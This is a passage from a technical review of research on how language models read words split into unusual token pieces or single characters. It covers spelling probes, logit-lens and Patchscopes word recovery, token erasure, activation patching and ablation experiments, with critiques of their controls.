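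The fine-tuning experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. A model that has learned to start fresh after a marker will stop copying both short tokens and misspellings. When both turns come from the same text, it has no reason to learn to stop copying either. So the experiments show that fine-tuning stops some feature of the prompt from carrying over into the reply, but not which one.

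One could test whether the model is copying short tokens or imitating misspelled text by looking at the tokens in its garbled replies. If it is copying short tokens, "hoome" should usually come out as single letters or other small pieces. If it is imitating misspelled text, it should write "hoome" with the tokenizer's usual tokens for that misspelling, since that is how misspelled words appear in training data.

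Another test would be to give a base model a prompt that has a real typo in nearly every word but is tokenized canonically. If the imitation explanation is right, the replies should be about as badly spelled as replies to split text. If they were much better, short tokens would be the more likely cause. Both may well contribute.

Zheng and colleagues hold that instruction-tuned models stay fluent because they aren't bound by the style of the instruction. This could be tested by tuning a model on misspelled instructions paired with equally misspelled responses. The training data would still have a template and separate turns, but no change of style between instruction and response. If the claim is right, the model should answer re-tokenized prompts in bad spelling.

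### Whether understanding also comes from instruction tuning

Zheng and colleagues' conclusion that robustness "arises in the instruction-tuning phase" is a fair description of fluent answers but not of comprehension. They report that the base model recognises split words about as well as the tuned one. The benchmark results can't show where comprehension comes from, because an untuned model could understand every question and still fail by writing gibberish.

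Other work also suggests that pretraining provides much of the ability. A footnote in *weird re tokenization symmetries and compression research* places the ability to read and write non-canonical text "already in pre-trained models" and adds that reinforcement learning doesn't fundamentally change it, but this is a remark in a research agenda, not a measured result. *Bring Your Own Data!* found no consistent effect of instruction tuning, which is consistent with this view, but its measurements come from old models.

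Instruction tuning also doesn't guarantee that a model will understand re-tokenized text. The instruction-tuned Mistral-7B model that Yang and colleagues tested could only guess. The smaller Llama model that Steger and colleagues tested also handled re-tokenized text poorly, even after fine-tuning on text in its usual tokenization.

Steger and colleagues also cite an opposing argument that large models are robust because of pretraining on huge and possibly noisy collections of text, and that fine-tuning on smaller, carefully selected datasets makes them more vulnerable. This is compatible with the results on fluency. Pretraining on messy text could teach a model to recognise words split into fragments, and fine-tuning could teach it to answer in good English while making other aspects of its behaviour depend more on the usual tokens. For instance, researchers have reported that safety training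 carries over to non-canonical input less reliably than comprehension does.

Ghosh and Jyothi describe the idea that robustness emerges after pretraining as a hypothesis. Their experiments don't test it because they include only instruction-tuned models.

A direct test would compare a base model with its tuned version on re-tokenized multiple-choice questions, scoring each option by the probability the model gives it. Neither model would have to generate text, so the base model's bad spelling couldn't affect the result. If re-tokenization reduced the base model's accuracy no more than its tuned version's across several model families, that would be strong evidence that comprehension comes from pretraining. A much larger loss in the base models would mean that tuning also improves comprehension.

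## What ordinary training teaches about spelling and whole words

Language models learn what a word means largely from the words around it. They give "cat" and "kitten" similar vectors because the two words appear in similar contexts. But pretraining data contains almost no re-tokenized text, so a model sees the sequence [c, at] in few or no contexts, and it is unclear how it could know what the sequence means.

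The LessWrong research agenda *Weird Re-Tokenization, Symmetries and Compression* concludes that models must work at a level that "can not be inferred from frequency patterns alone", because they can still handle a prompt that has been entirely re-tokenized.

A model can understand a token sequence it has never seen. Almost every long sentence is such a sequence, and the model understands it by combining familiar tokens. The tokens "c" and "at" are familiar too, but they are harder to combine because "cat" doesn't get its meaning from "c" and "at" the way a sentence gets its meaning from its words. To combine them, the model needs some knowledge of how its tokens are spelled, a general way to turn fragments into words, or both.

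The agenda later gives one such explanation. Ordinary text is full of words that the tokenizer splits, such as rare words, names, foreign words and variable names in code. Predicting this text gives a model constant practice in combining pieces, and the model may apply the same skill to pieces it has never seen together. It would still be learning from frequency patterns, but from general patterns in how pieces combine.

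The agenda also raises the possibility that models may handle non-canonical text only because their training is incomplete. A model that hasn't fully learned which sequences never occur will sometimes produce one. A commenter found fewer non-canonical output tokens in larger models, which fits this idea, though the agenda's authors replied that they had not seen this trend. Incomplete training could explain why models write non-canonical tokens, but it doesn't explain well why they understand them, since the larger Qwen and Gemma models read character-level text much better than the smaller ones.

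The same commenter trained a toy model to add three-digit numbers, using sums written with one, two or three digits per token. It learned to add when each digit was a separate token but failed when a token held several digits. So learning to handle a string in one tokenization doesn't guarantee success with another, even when the training data includes both. The result is only loosely comparable to reading, because writing an answer as three tokens gives the network three rounds of computation instead of one, and the commenter chose a network just small enough to need the extra rounds.

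### Finding letters in a token's vector

A token's number doesn't encode its letters, so any spelling information in its vector must come from training. Researchers look for this information with a probe, a small classifier that they train on the vectors without changing the language model. If the probe correctly identifies letters in tokens that were not in its training set, the vectors must contain information about spelling.

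Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, trained a separate probe for each letter of the alphabet to predict whether a token contains that letter. Half of the tokens in each dataset contained the letter. Forms of the same word, such as "walk" and "walked", were kept in the same part of the data so that a probe couldn't succeed by recognising a related word from its training set. The table gives average F1 scores, which combine false alarms and missed letters into one number. Guessing would score about 50.

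| Source of the vectors | F1 score | Same test with random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 93.7 | 48.4 |
| RoBERTa | 86.4 | 47.3 |
| GPT-2 | 84.3 | 52.3 |
| BERT (cased) | 78.5 | 47.1 |
| GloVe | 67.6 | 49.6 |

GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, was the largest model tested. GloVe is an older method that gives each word one vector based on the words that occur near it. GloVe scored well above chance, so the words that occur near a word provide some information about its letters.

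Grammar is one reason a probe can predict which letters a word contains. About 12% of English words contain a "y", but 85% of adverbs do, so a probe that can recognise adverbs will often guess "y" correctly. To measure this effect, Kaushal and Mahowald trained probes on grammatical information alone, such as whether a token is a noun or a name. The better of the two versions they describe scored 61.2, so grammar can account for only a small part of GPT-J's 93.7.

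Models might also pick up spelling from alphabetical lists. A token's first letter should then be much easier to detect than the rest, but the probe found 95.2% of first letters and 94.5% of second letters. Another possibility is that the training data sometimes spells out common words, as in "t h e". Common tokens should then be the easiest to probe, but they were slightly harder, if anything. Tests on a multilingual model gave scores between 76 and 82 for Latin, Cyrillic, Arabic and Devanagari letters, so the effect isn't limited to English.

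Spelling a token takes more than knowing which letters it contains. Itzhak and Levy (2021), in *Models In a Spelling Bee*, trained a probe to spell out a token from its vector, one letter at a time. After training on 32,000 tokens, it perfectly spelled 32.9% of unseen tokens from GPT-2's vectors, 40.9% from those of the Arabic model AraBERT, and none from random vectors.

Similar words in the training set account for some of this success, because a probe that has learned "dog" can guess "dogs". Itzhak and Levy therefore removed each test token's 20 nearest neighbours from the training set, along with other forms of the same word. The result for GPT-2 fell to 16.5%. This score makes the spelling look worse than it is, because one wrong letter makes the whole word count as wrong. A speller that got each letter right 77% of the time, independently of the others, would spell only about 16% of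 seven-letter words perfectly.

The vectors can encode far more spelling than this. When Itzhak and Levy trained a set of vectors specifically to encode spelling, a new probe could spell 93.5% of unseen tokens from them. They then trained a RoBERTa model starting from such vectors. Within 1,000 steps, its prediction error nearly matched that of a model started from random vectors, and the two never differed by more than 0.01 after that. Either the ordinary model quickly learns the spelling it needs, or spelling doesn't help much in predicting text, and the experiment can't show which.

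### Why predicting text rewards spelling

Kaushal and Mahowald suggest that models learn spelling partly because the tokenizer splits related strings so differently. Their example uses the GPT-2 tokenizer, which GPT-J also uses.

| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| "dictionary" after a space | dictionary |
| "dictionary" with no space before it | d + ictionary |
| "dictionaries" after a space | diction + aries |
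| "dictionaries" with no space before it | d + iction + aries |
| "dicionary", a typo | d + icion + ary |

Each row is a canonical tokenization, so ordinary text can contain all of them. Together they use eight different tokens. A model that treated these tokens as unrelated would have to learn about dictionaries several times over. It could memorise that "d" followed by "ictionary" means the same as "dictionary", and do the same for every other word, but learning how tokens are spelled would cover all these cases, as well as combinations that never occurred in training.

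The exact sequence [c, at] may never have appeared in training, but a great many words have appeared split in more than one way, with similar text around them each time. This largely explains how a model can handle a split it has never encountered. Kaushal and Mahowald estimate that a long word like "dictionary" has over 200 different tokenizations in one sixth of the Pile, a large collection of training text, counting all the word's forms and misspellings.

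They tested the idea by training simple word vectors on text with different amounts of variation in how words were split. The method, CBOW, learns to predict a token from its neighbours. The letter probe scored 63.2 with GPT-J's usual tokenization, 66.0 when 5% of words were re-split at random, and 62.3 when half were. They think too much variation left the model with too few examples of each token, since the training text was only 1.1 billion characters long.

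The 2.8-point gain was consistent across repeated runs but small, and CBOW has none of the layers that let a transformer combine tokens. The experiment is better evidence that varied tokenization can teach spelling than that large models learn spelling mainly this way. The models in the earlier table also differ in size and training data, so we can't determine this from their scores.

### Having the letters and using them

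More recent work suggests that the vectors contain only part of what a model knows about spelling. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) found that language models can spell out single tokens when asked, but its section on the vectors is titled "Embeddings do not Know Characters". A linear probe, which can only compute weighted sums of the numbers in a vector, couldn't extract the letters, so the paper used a more flexible probe.

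The apparent conflict with Kaushal and Mahowald arises because their probe detects whether a token contains an "a" anywhere, while the newer probe has to name the letter at a particular position. Itzhak and Levy's probe also needed the order of the letters, and it succeeded much less often than the letter-detection scores would suggest. A vector may therefore record many of a token's letters without recording their order well. If a model can spell a token better than any probe can from its vector, the later layers must supply the missing information.

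A model may have this knowledge without being able to use it. Chatbots became notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry", and benchmarks such as CUTE (2024) test how well models understand their own tokens. *CharBench* (2025) asks models to count letters and to find a letter's position in a word. The paper reports that the tokenization properties it examined played no significant role and that other properties were more closely related to performance, although people often blame tokenization for mistakes on such questions.

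A wrong letter count is weak evidence that a model hasn't learned how a word is spelled. Counting also requires going through the letters and keeping a running total, and a model that has learned the spelling could still make a mistake in doing so.

Knowing that the token "cat" contains a "c", an "a" and a "t" lets a model get from the word to its letters, but a model reading re-tokenized text such as [c, at] also has to get from the pieces to the word. Kaushal and Mahowald came closer to testing this when they gave a probe the vectors of two GPT-J tokens and asked whether one string was part of the other, as "ome" is part of "some". The probe scored 86.6, against 70.0 with random vectors. But it was given both tokens, whereas a model reading [c, at] has to find "cat" among tens of thousands of possibilities.

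### Turning a hidden state back into a word

Researchers look for the whole word in the hidden states, the vectors that the network computes for each position at each layer. Each layer adds something to the hidden state it receives, so the vector for "at" in [c, at] can start out representing only "at" and later represent "cat". Researchers have two main ways to check whether this has happened.

The simpler one, called the logit lens, compares the hidden state h with the vector of every item v in the vocabulary and picks the item with the highest score:

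score(v) = eᵥ · h,

where eᵥ is the vector for v, and the dot means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. Most researchers take eᵥ from the output layer, because they want to know which token the model is about to predict. To find out which word the model has just read, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, used the input vectors instead. If the hidden state at the end of [ca, ts] is closest to the input vector for "cats", the method counts the word as recovered.

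This can't work for a word like "northeastern", which Llama 2 always splits into several tokens, because the vocabulary has no single vector to compare with. For such words, Kaplan and colleagues used a method called Patchscopes. They took the hidden state at the word's last token and used it as the input vector for X in the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)". If the model wrote out the original word, the vector must have contained enough information to identify it.

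### How often whole words appear

Kaplan and colleagues took words from Wikipedia articles and gave the model the 100 tokens before each word as context. They split single-token words at random into two to five pieces, or added a typo by swapping, deleting or inserting a letter. They left words that were already several tokens long unchanged. The results below are for Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, which has 32 layers.

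| Input | Method | Recovered at the best layers | Recovered at any layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-token word, artificially split | Logit lens | over 80%, around layer 15 | 93.2% |
| Single-token word with a typo | Logit lens | about 40%, around layer 15 | 66% |
| Word of several canonical tokens | Patchscopes | 64%, layers 5 to 7 | 77.4% |

Only the first row directly concerns non-canonical tokenization. Its rate of over 80% is high, given that the right answer had to rank above every other token in a vocabulary of about 32,000. This version of Llama 2 is a base model, so instruction tuning can't be the cause, which supports the view that pretraining provides much of the ability to understand re-tokenized text.

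The model recovered words with typos about half as often as correctly spelled words that were split into pieces. Zheng and colleagues proposed that models process split words as if they were misspelled. If so, split words are a much easier kind of misspelling, as expected, because the pieces contain all the right letters in the right order, while a typo removes or changes some of that information.

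Patchscopes and the logit lens measure different things, so the bottom row can't show that naturally split words are harder than artificially split ones. A model could also fail to repeat a word because it didn't follow the unusual prompt. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the 22.6% of words they never recovered may be missing from the model's inner lexicon, their name for a store of whole words that extends beyond the tokenizer's vocabulary. Some of those words may instead be in a form the prompt couldn't bring out.

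The model might also have used context to guess a split word, since the 100 tokens before it were canonical. When Kaplan and colleagues removed the context, the recovery rates were only slightly lower, so most of the information must come from the pieces. This partly answers the agenda's objection that error correction from neighbouring words can't work when those words are also split. However, the experiment never split a whole passage, and pieces from a random split are usually longer than single letters.

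Another of their experiments tested whether the network distinguishes words from meaningless combinations of tokens. They took 10,000 real words of two to four tokens and shuffled the tokens to make nonwords, keeping common endings like "ing" at the end. A simple classifier then labelled each hidden state according to the four most similar examples. Its accuracy was close to chance at the first layers but reached 89% by layer 13. At the second-to-last token of longer words, accuracy was only 61%, so the hidden states of words and nonwords differ mainly once the word is complete.

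### What disappears when a word is complete

Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, studied the same process by testing whether information about individual tokens fades when the network turns several of them into one word. They trained linear probes on the hidden states of Llama 2 and Llama 3 to identify the current token, the next one, and each of the three before it.

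At most positions, the probes could still identify the current and previous tokens after the early layers. But their accuracy dropped sharply at the last token of a word like "northeastern" or a name like "Star Wars". Earlier tokens of the name didn't show the same drop. Feucht and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that the network is replacing information about the individual tokens with a representation of the whole word or name.

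They also turned the effect into a score for finding such units in a text. Let δ(t, i) be how much the probability that the probe gives to the correct token at position t + i falls between layer 1 and layer 9, using the hidden state at position t. For a sequence of n tokens from position p to position q, the score is

ψ = [δ(q, 0) + Σₜ Σᵢ s(t, i) δ(t, i)] / (1 + 2n),

where t runs from p to q and i is −1 or −2. The sign s is +1 if token t + i lies inside the sequence and −1 if it lies outside. For the name "Calgary", split as [Cal, g, ary], all three tokens together should score well. The shorter sequence [g, ary] loses points, because at "g" the network also drops information about "Cal", which is evidence that the unit starts earlier.

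In 500 Wikipedia articles, the method found about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2. Of these, 44.9% were multi-token words or names, but the method found less than 2% of all such words in the articles. For Llama 3, only 5% of the sequences were words or names, though others were plausible units like "gold medalists". Llama 3's larger vocabulary has single tokens for many words, so the expressions left for the model to combine may be longer. The score is therefore a poor way to list the words a model knows, even though the probes' accuracy clearly drops on average.

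Erasure also makes it less likely that the model repeats "northeastern" in the Patchscopes result merely from a list of the four tokens in the vector, without treating them as a word. The tokens become harder for a linear probe to read at about the same depth at which Patchscopes works best, although the probe can miss information that the network has stored in another form. Erasure at the last position doesn't remove the spelling from the whole network, because attention can still access the earlier tokens' hidden states.

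Later work suggests that meaning and spelling coexist in different parts of the same vector. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) used the weights of attention heads in Llama 2, some of which copy word meanings and others literal tokens. After they transformed the hidden states using the meaning heads, sums such as Athens − Greece + China gave the right answer, Beijing, in 80% of cases, compared with 47% without the transformation. With the token heads, they could calculate "dancing" from coding − code + dance. A probe may therefore have failed because it was applied to the wrong part of the vector.

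### Stored words or assembled ones

Kaplan and colleagues propose that the network looks words up in an "inner lexicon". In their account, attention first gathers the pieces of a word at its last token, and feed-forward layers then retrieve the whole word. In two-token words, attention from the second token to the first was high in the first two or three layers and then fell by up to 90%. In the typo experiment, the output of the feed-forward layers matched the intended word a few layers before the hidden state did.

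Some words may not need an entry of their own. Reif, Kaplan and Schwartz (2025), in *Vocab Diet*, showed that a model's vector for "walked" is close to its vector for "walk" plus an offset, and that the same offset works for other verbs. A network could therefore compute the meaning of [walk, ed] by adding the ending's meaning to the verb's. They report on their project page that replacing separate tokens with such offsets shrank the vocabulary by up to 10% without changing the model's weights. But no rule of grammar could form "northeastern" from "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", so for splits like that the network must have learned something about that word or its spelling.

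In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) studied how models assemble words from pieces. They split single-token English words and compared two hidden states near the end of the network, one at the last piece and one for the intact word. The model's top next-token prediction was the same as for the intact word 78% of the time in the fifth of splits with the most similar hidden states, but only 24% of the time in the least similar fifth.

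A split that follows a word's grammar can work worse than one that doesn't, even when one of its pieces means nearly the same as the whole word. When Llama 2 receives "advanced" as [ad, vanced], it continues much as it would after the whole word. After the more grammatical split [advance, d], its predictions include "raft" and "iet", apparently because it takes the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet".

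To find out which parts of the network combine the pieces, the researchers used activation patching, copying one component's output from one run of the model into another. They compared successful and failed splits that shared a token. For example, the model rebuilds "poor" well from [po, or] but "error" badly from [err, or]. Both end in the same token, so any difference at that position must come from the first piece.

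In pairs like this, copying the attention output from the successful run into the failed one at the second of the network's 32 layers closed 53% of the gap between the two runs. In pairs that shared their first token, such as [fo, lder] and [fo, od], copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the feed-forward output closed 53%. So attention brings information about the earlier piece to the last one, and the feed-forward layer combines the two.

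In a check on ordinary word pairs, copying the same attention output between phrases like "the cat" and "a cat" closed about 6% of the gap, compared with 51% for split words on a comparable measure. The operation evidently matters much more for joining the pieces of a split word than for reading neighbouring words in general.

This happens much earlier than layer 15, where Kaplan and colleagues most often recovered split words, but the two studies measure different things. Patching shows when the last piece has enough information for the later layers to finish processing the word. Kaplan and colleagues used the logit lens, which shows when the hidden state resembles the word's input vector, and that can take longer.

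Busigin and Pinter found the same division of labour in all twelve models they tested, from eight families. In models with rotary position encoding, which lets attention use the distance between tokens directly, the process took one to five layers. In models that learn a separate vector for each position, it took five to ten. An earlier study, *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025), found signs of the process in GPT-2's first layer by examining the weights alone, without giving the model any text. ("Detokenization" is the usual name for combining tokens into words.)

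They disagree with Kaplan and colleagues that the feed-forward layer looks up a stored entry for the word. When they multiplied the layer's output by a factor between 0 and 1, the similarity to the intact word rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95, which they argue rules out lookup. The test doesn't seem able to show that, because half of a stored vector for "poor" would still move the hidden state part of the way towards "poor". A better test would gradually change the layer's input and check whether its output suddenly switches from one word to another.

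The disagreement is also narrower than it sounds, because Kaplan and colleagues describe their lexicon as "soft". In their account, a word's representation can combine several stored vectors from more than one layer. The boundary between such a lexicon and a general method of combining pieces is unclear.

### Whether the network uses what researchers can read

A successful probe shows that a vector contains information, but not that the network uses it. A token's vector could encode its letters only as a by-product of learning grammar and related word forms. None of the spelling probes intervenes in the model, so they can't show whether it uses those letters to interpret [c, at].

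The evidence for whole words is stronger because researchers have tested it by intervening in the model. Kaplan and colleagues split words like "eating" into "eat" and "ing", found the feed-forward outputs that matched the whole word, and removed them. This affected only about 5% of layers, but recovery of the word fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen outputs made little difference. The result is less impressive than it looks, because they measured resemblance to the word after removing the vectors that resembled it.

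Their test with capital cities is more informative because it measures what the model answers. Llama 2 completed "The capital of [country] is" correctly 95% of the time with intact country names and 88% with split ones. Removing random feed-forward outputs lowered accuracy on split names to 74%, and removing the outputs that matched the country's name lowered it to 41%. The model evidently relies on these matching outputs, but it may need them to recall facts about the country as well as to put the name back together. Only a comparison with the same removal for intact names could separate these two uses.

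Kaplan and colleagues also used the recovered vectors to add vocabulary entries for words that Llama 2 normally splits. They based each entry on the hidden state from which the model could repeat the word, and trained two small correction matrices while leaving the original model unchanged. On Wikipedia text, the expanded model predicted the next token correctly 51.9% of the time, almost the same as the original's 52.2%. When the entries were instead made by averaging the vectors of each word's pieces, accuracy was 47.3%.

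The difference was much larger in Arabic, where the recovered vectors gave 53.2% and the averages 21.1%. Both methods received the same extra training, so the hidden states must contain something useful that an average of the pieces lacks. The expanded vocabulary also shortened the text by 10.5% to 14.5% across three datasets. However, Kaplan and colleagues added only words that the model had already repeated successfully, so they did not test the method on words it failed to repeat.

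Patching gives the most direct evidence, because it transfers one component's output and changes which word the later layers represent, but it also has the narrowest range. Busigin and Pinter need an intact token for comparison, so they can study "table" split into pieces but not a rare name that the tokenizer always splits. Their splits had at most six tokens. Two-token words needed about two layers to mostly recover and six-token words needed about six, with most of the increase coming from the third token.

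A sentence split into single letters is harder, since many words have more than six letters and every neighbouring word is split too. Yang and colleagues found that attention heads in the early layers can still rebuild words from such input.

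## How a network rebuilds words from single characters

When a model receives "What is natural gas?" one character at a time, no token in its input stands for "gas". Yang and colleagues argue that the network rebuilds the words and then processes the question much as usual, rather than working with letters all the way to the answer. They use the term word recovery to mean that the canonical tokens of a text reappear in the hidden states when the model received the text as smaller pieces.

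The idea that early layers join tokens into words goes back to a 2022 study, according to *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*. That study found neurons that respond to "Libertarian", which the tokenizer had split into "Libert" and "arian". A single character narrows down the word much less, since thousands of words begin with "g" but only a few begin with "Libert".

Yang and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, without extra training. The questions came from four multiple-choice datasets: ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA.

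Character-level input removes the boundaries between tokens but keeps the spaces, which appear as "_" in their paper's example about the capital of France. The paper says that this input removes explicit word boundaries, but the spaces still mark where most words begin and end. The network only has to work out which word each run of letters spells. Input without spaces, such as "whatisnaturalgas", would be harder to read.

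### Finding "gas" in the hidden states

To detect a recovered word, the researchers compare each hidden state with the input vectors of the whole vocabulary, as Kaplan and colleagues did for words in a few pieces. For the character at position j and layer ℓ, the hidden state h gives a probability for every token:

p = softmax(E h),

where E is the table of input vectors. They keep the five tokens with the highest probability. Pooling these over all positions in the text gives a set P(ℓ). If T is the set of canonical tokens in the text, with duplicates removed, the recovery score at layer ℓ is

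R(ℓ) = |T ∩ P(ℓ)| / |T|,

which is the proportion of distinct canonical tokens that turn up somewhere in the pool.

Suppose the canonical tokens of the example question are "What", "is", "natural", "gas" and "?". The character-level version has 20 tokens, counting the three spaces, so the pool can contain up to 100 different candidates. The table shows invented examples of the candidates that five of the positions might give at some early layer.

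| Position | Five closest tokens | Canonical token found |
|---|---|---|
| "t" in "What" | t, What, at, hat, what | What |
| "s" in "is" | s, is, his, as, this | is |
| "l" in "natural" | l, al, ural, real, oral | none |
| "s" in "gas" | s, gas, as, gases, has | gas |
| "?" | ?, !, ., ;, : | ? |

If the other 15 positions add nothing, the score at this layer is 4/5, or 80%. If "natural" appears two layers later and the other words are still there, the score rises to 100%. A word normally can't appear before its last letter, because each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. At the "g", only the earlier context can indicate whether the word will be "gas", "green" or "government".

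The question mark is a single-character token in both tokenizations, so its input vector is present before the first layer runs and the network doesn't have to rebuild it. One-character tokens can therefore raise the score without any rebuilding, and in this example the increase is a fifth. Yang and colleagues also analyse recovery by token length, which is the right way to avoid confusing these cases with real words.

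### How many tokens reappear

The score varies by layer, so the next table gives each model's maximum across layers. The table then gives the percentage points of accuracy each model lost when it received characters instead of canonical tokens.

| Question set | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 96.8% / 3.5 | 53.8% / 2.3 | 69.9% / 35.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 96.6% / 4.0 | 55.4% / 4.0 | 71.2% / 33.8 |
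| CommonsenseQA | 96.4% / 5.9 | 51.1% / 9.1 | 55.9% / 33.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 95.7% / 7.8 | 51.6% / 8.2 | 58.6% / 30.8 |

Gemma recovers nearly all the tokens in its early layers, and its score stays high through the rest of the network. Llama recovers about a quarter of the tokens in its early layers and most of the others in the middle and late layers, where its score rises sharply. An earlier version of the paper also describes Qwen as recovering tokens in two stages, but the current version describes only Llama this way. Each model's curves look much the same on all four question sets.

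These scores are far higher than random candidates would produce. A 300-character question yields at most 1,500 candidates, and if these were drawn at random from a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, they would include any given canonical token about 1% of the time. But common words like "the" and "of" may well appear at many positions whatever the text is, so a better baseline would compare the candidates from one question with the canonical tokens of another.

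The measure is also more lenient than the one Kaplan and colleagues used, which required the right word to rank first at the word's last piece. Here the word can rank as low as fifth, at any position. Yang and colleagues checked both choices. When they kept between one and 20 candidates per position, scores rose with the number kept, but recovery began at about the same layers and the curves had similar shapes.

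The researchers also ran a stricter count, which included a token only if it appeared at one of its own characters. This kept "is" from being counted as recovered just because it came up at the "s" of "gas". The scores were only slightly lower, and the differences between models remained.

This second check also shows that the model's predictions of upcoming tokens can't account for much of the pooled score. In late layers, a hidden state increasingly represents the token the model is about to predict. After reading "natural", a model might predict "gas", and the pooled score would count "gas" as recovered even if the network hadn't combined its letters into a word. But most of the recovered tokens appear at their own letters, where the model should be predicting the rest of the word or whatever follows it.

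Yang and colleagues report that recovery also occurs with random tokenization. This is less surprising because Kaplan and colleagues had already recovered many randomly split words.

### Subtracting the word

To test whether the network uses the recovered words, Yang and colleagues removed each word's direction from the hidden states and measured how many questions the model still answered correctly. At each character of a canonical token t, they changed the hidden state h to

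h − (h · w) w,

where w is the token's vector in the output layer, which the model uses to predict t. If w has length 1, this takes away exactly the part of h that points in the direction of w and leaves everything at right angles to it.

In a two-dimensional example, let w = (0.6, 0.8) be the direction for "gas" and h = (1, 3) the hidden state at the letter "s". Then h · w = 3, and subtracting 3w = (1.8, 2.4) from h leaves (−0.8, 0.6). The dot product of this vector with w is zero, so the network can no longer find "gas" along that direction.

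They applied the subtraction from varying starting layers through to the last layer. When it began in the early layers, where canonical tokens first become recoverable, accuracy fell substantially in all three models. As the starting layer moved deeper, accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off. In Llama, starting in the early layers reduced accuracy a lot even though only about a quarter of the tokens were recoverable there, while starting after the second rise in recovery made little difference.

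Yang and colleagues conclude that recovered words are a necessary intermediate step, and that the few tokens Llama recovers early matter much more than the many it recovers later. The results count against the view that the network uses letters alone, since removing a word's direction should then have little effect. But the design makes it hard to tell how necessary the recovered words are, or at which layers they are needed.

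In a network with 28 layers, a subtraction that starts at layer 3 runs 26 times, and one that starts at layer 20 runs nine times. An early start would therefore tend to do more damage even if no layer mattered more than the others. The levelling off is some evidence against this explanation, because damage that depended only on the number of subtractions should shrink gradually until the last layer. Still, because the subtraction continues through all the later layers, the damage from an early start can't show which layers were responsible. For Llama, it also can't show that the early quarter of the tokens mattered because they appeared early.

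The levelling off has another possible cause, unrelated to words. The model gives its answer at the end of the prompt, and by the late layers that position already holds the relevant information from the question. Any change to the question's hidden states after that would do little harm, and even setting them all to zero might produce the same plateau. Yang and colleagues themselves say that the network has by then "consumed" the recovered words. That reading is reasonable, but it concerns when information leaves the letters, not what form the information had.

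### What a control would add

Yang and colleagues report no run in which they subtracted a different direction or limited the subtraction to a single layer. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) includes similar comparisons for a different intervention. Removing 20 dimensions that carried information about position from the output of certain attention heads raised the model's prediction error by 0.0117. Removing 20 random dimensions raised it by 0.0011, and removing the original 20 from heads that didn't write to them raised it by 0.0003.

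Removing a random direction would be too easy a control for word recovery. Hidden states in these models have several thousand dimensions, so removing a random direction would barely change any particular state. Subtracting the vector of an unrelated word would be a fairer comparison. Word vectors tend to have something in common, so subtracting the vector for "table" from the hidden states at the letters of "gas" would show how much of the damage comes from losing that common part.

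Subtracting the right word also removes more than the word's identity. In the two-dimensional example, let the vector for "gases" be (0.8, 0.6). Its product with the hidden state falls from 2.6 to about −0.3, so the subtraction removes "gases" along with "gas". Real vectors have far more room to differ, but those of related words still overlap, so the subtraction may also remove some general information about meaning that the network could have obtained without identifying the exact token.

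Applying the same subtraction to canonical input, where the network has no words to rebuild, would be an easy further comparison. If accuracy fell just as much, the experiment would mainly show that a model needs to know which words are in the question, which is hardly in doubt. Similar damage at similar layers under both tokenizations would be fairly good evidence for the more interesting claim that character-level input reaches the answer through the same representations as canonical input.

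Multiple-choice prompts usually label the answer options with letters such as A and B, which are canonical one-character tokens. If the subtraction included these labels, the model could fail because it could no longer match each label to its option. Leaving all one-character tokens out of the subtraction would rule out this cause.

The detection experiment also uses input vectors, while the subtraction experiment uses output vectors. This makes no difference in models that use the same set for both, but Qwen2.5-7B has separate sets, so the researchers subtracted a different direction from its hidden states than the one they had used to detect the word.

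### Blocking attention within a word

The letters of "gas" start at three separate positions, and only attention moves information between positions. Yang and colleagues therefore expected recovery of the word to depend on attention between characters of the same canonical token, which they call in-group attention. They switched it off by setting the attention score between any two of those characters to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the attention weight zero. Each letter could still attend to the rest of the text.

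While it lasts, this cuts the letters off from one another completely, because information can only travel to later positions and every position between "g" and "s" belongs to the same word. But positions after the word can still attend to all three letters, so the network could in principle rebuild the word at the question mark.

Blocking in-group attention from an early layer through the last one lowered accuracy substantially on all four question sets. Blocking it from a later layer onward had a much smaller effect, but as with the subtraction, a later start also means that the intervention covers fewer layers.

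Yang and colleagues avoided this problem in a further test, which blocked in-group attention only in the first five layers and measured the recovery score throughout the network. Attention could still carry information between letters in the later layers, but recovery was consistently lower in every model and on every question set. So the later layers don't fully make up for the loss of in-group attention in the early ones. This is the paper's best evidence about timing, although the test measured only recovery, not accuracy, and blocking five middle layers instead would have been a useful comparison.

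Blocking attention to some characters also increases the attention to everything else, because the softmax makes the remaining weights add up to 1. Suppose the "s" in "gas" normally gives 0.3 of its attention to "g", 0.2 to "a", 0.1 to itself and 0.4 to the rest of the text. The rule as the paper writes it also blocks a character's attention to itself, so the whole 0.6 is removed and the weights on the rest of the text grow by a factor of 2.5. The network then receives too much information from the other words as well as too little from this one. Blocking attention to the same number of letters in a neighbouring word would show how much harm the extra weight does by itself.

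In one example from the paper, the model receives "What is the capital of France?" in single characters, and the researchers block in-group attention only for the letters of "France". Normally the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9998.

| Answer | Probability with "France" blocked |
|---|---|
| Paris | 0.181 |
| Rome | 0.169 |
| Berlin | 0.117 |
| Madrid | 0.066 |
| Toronto | 0.047 |

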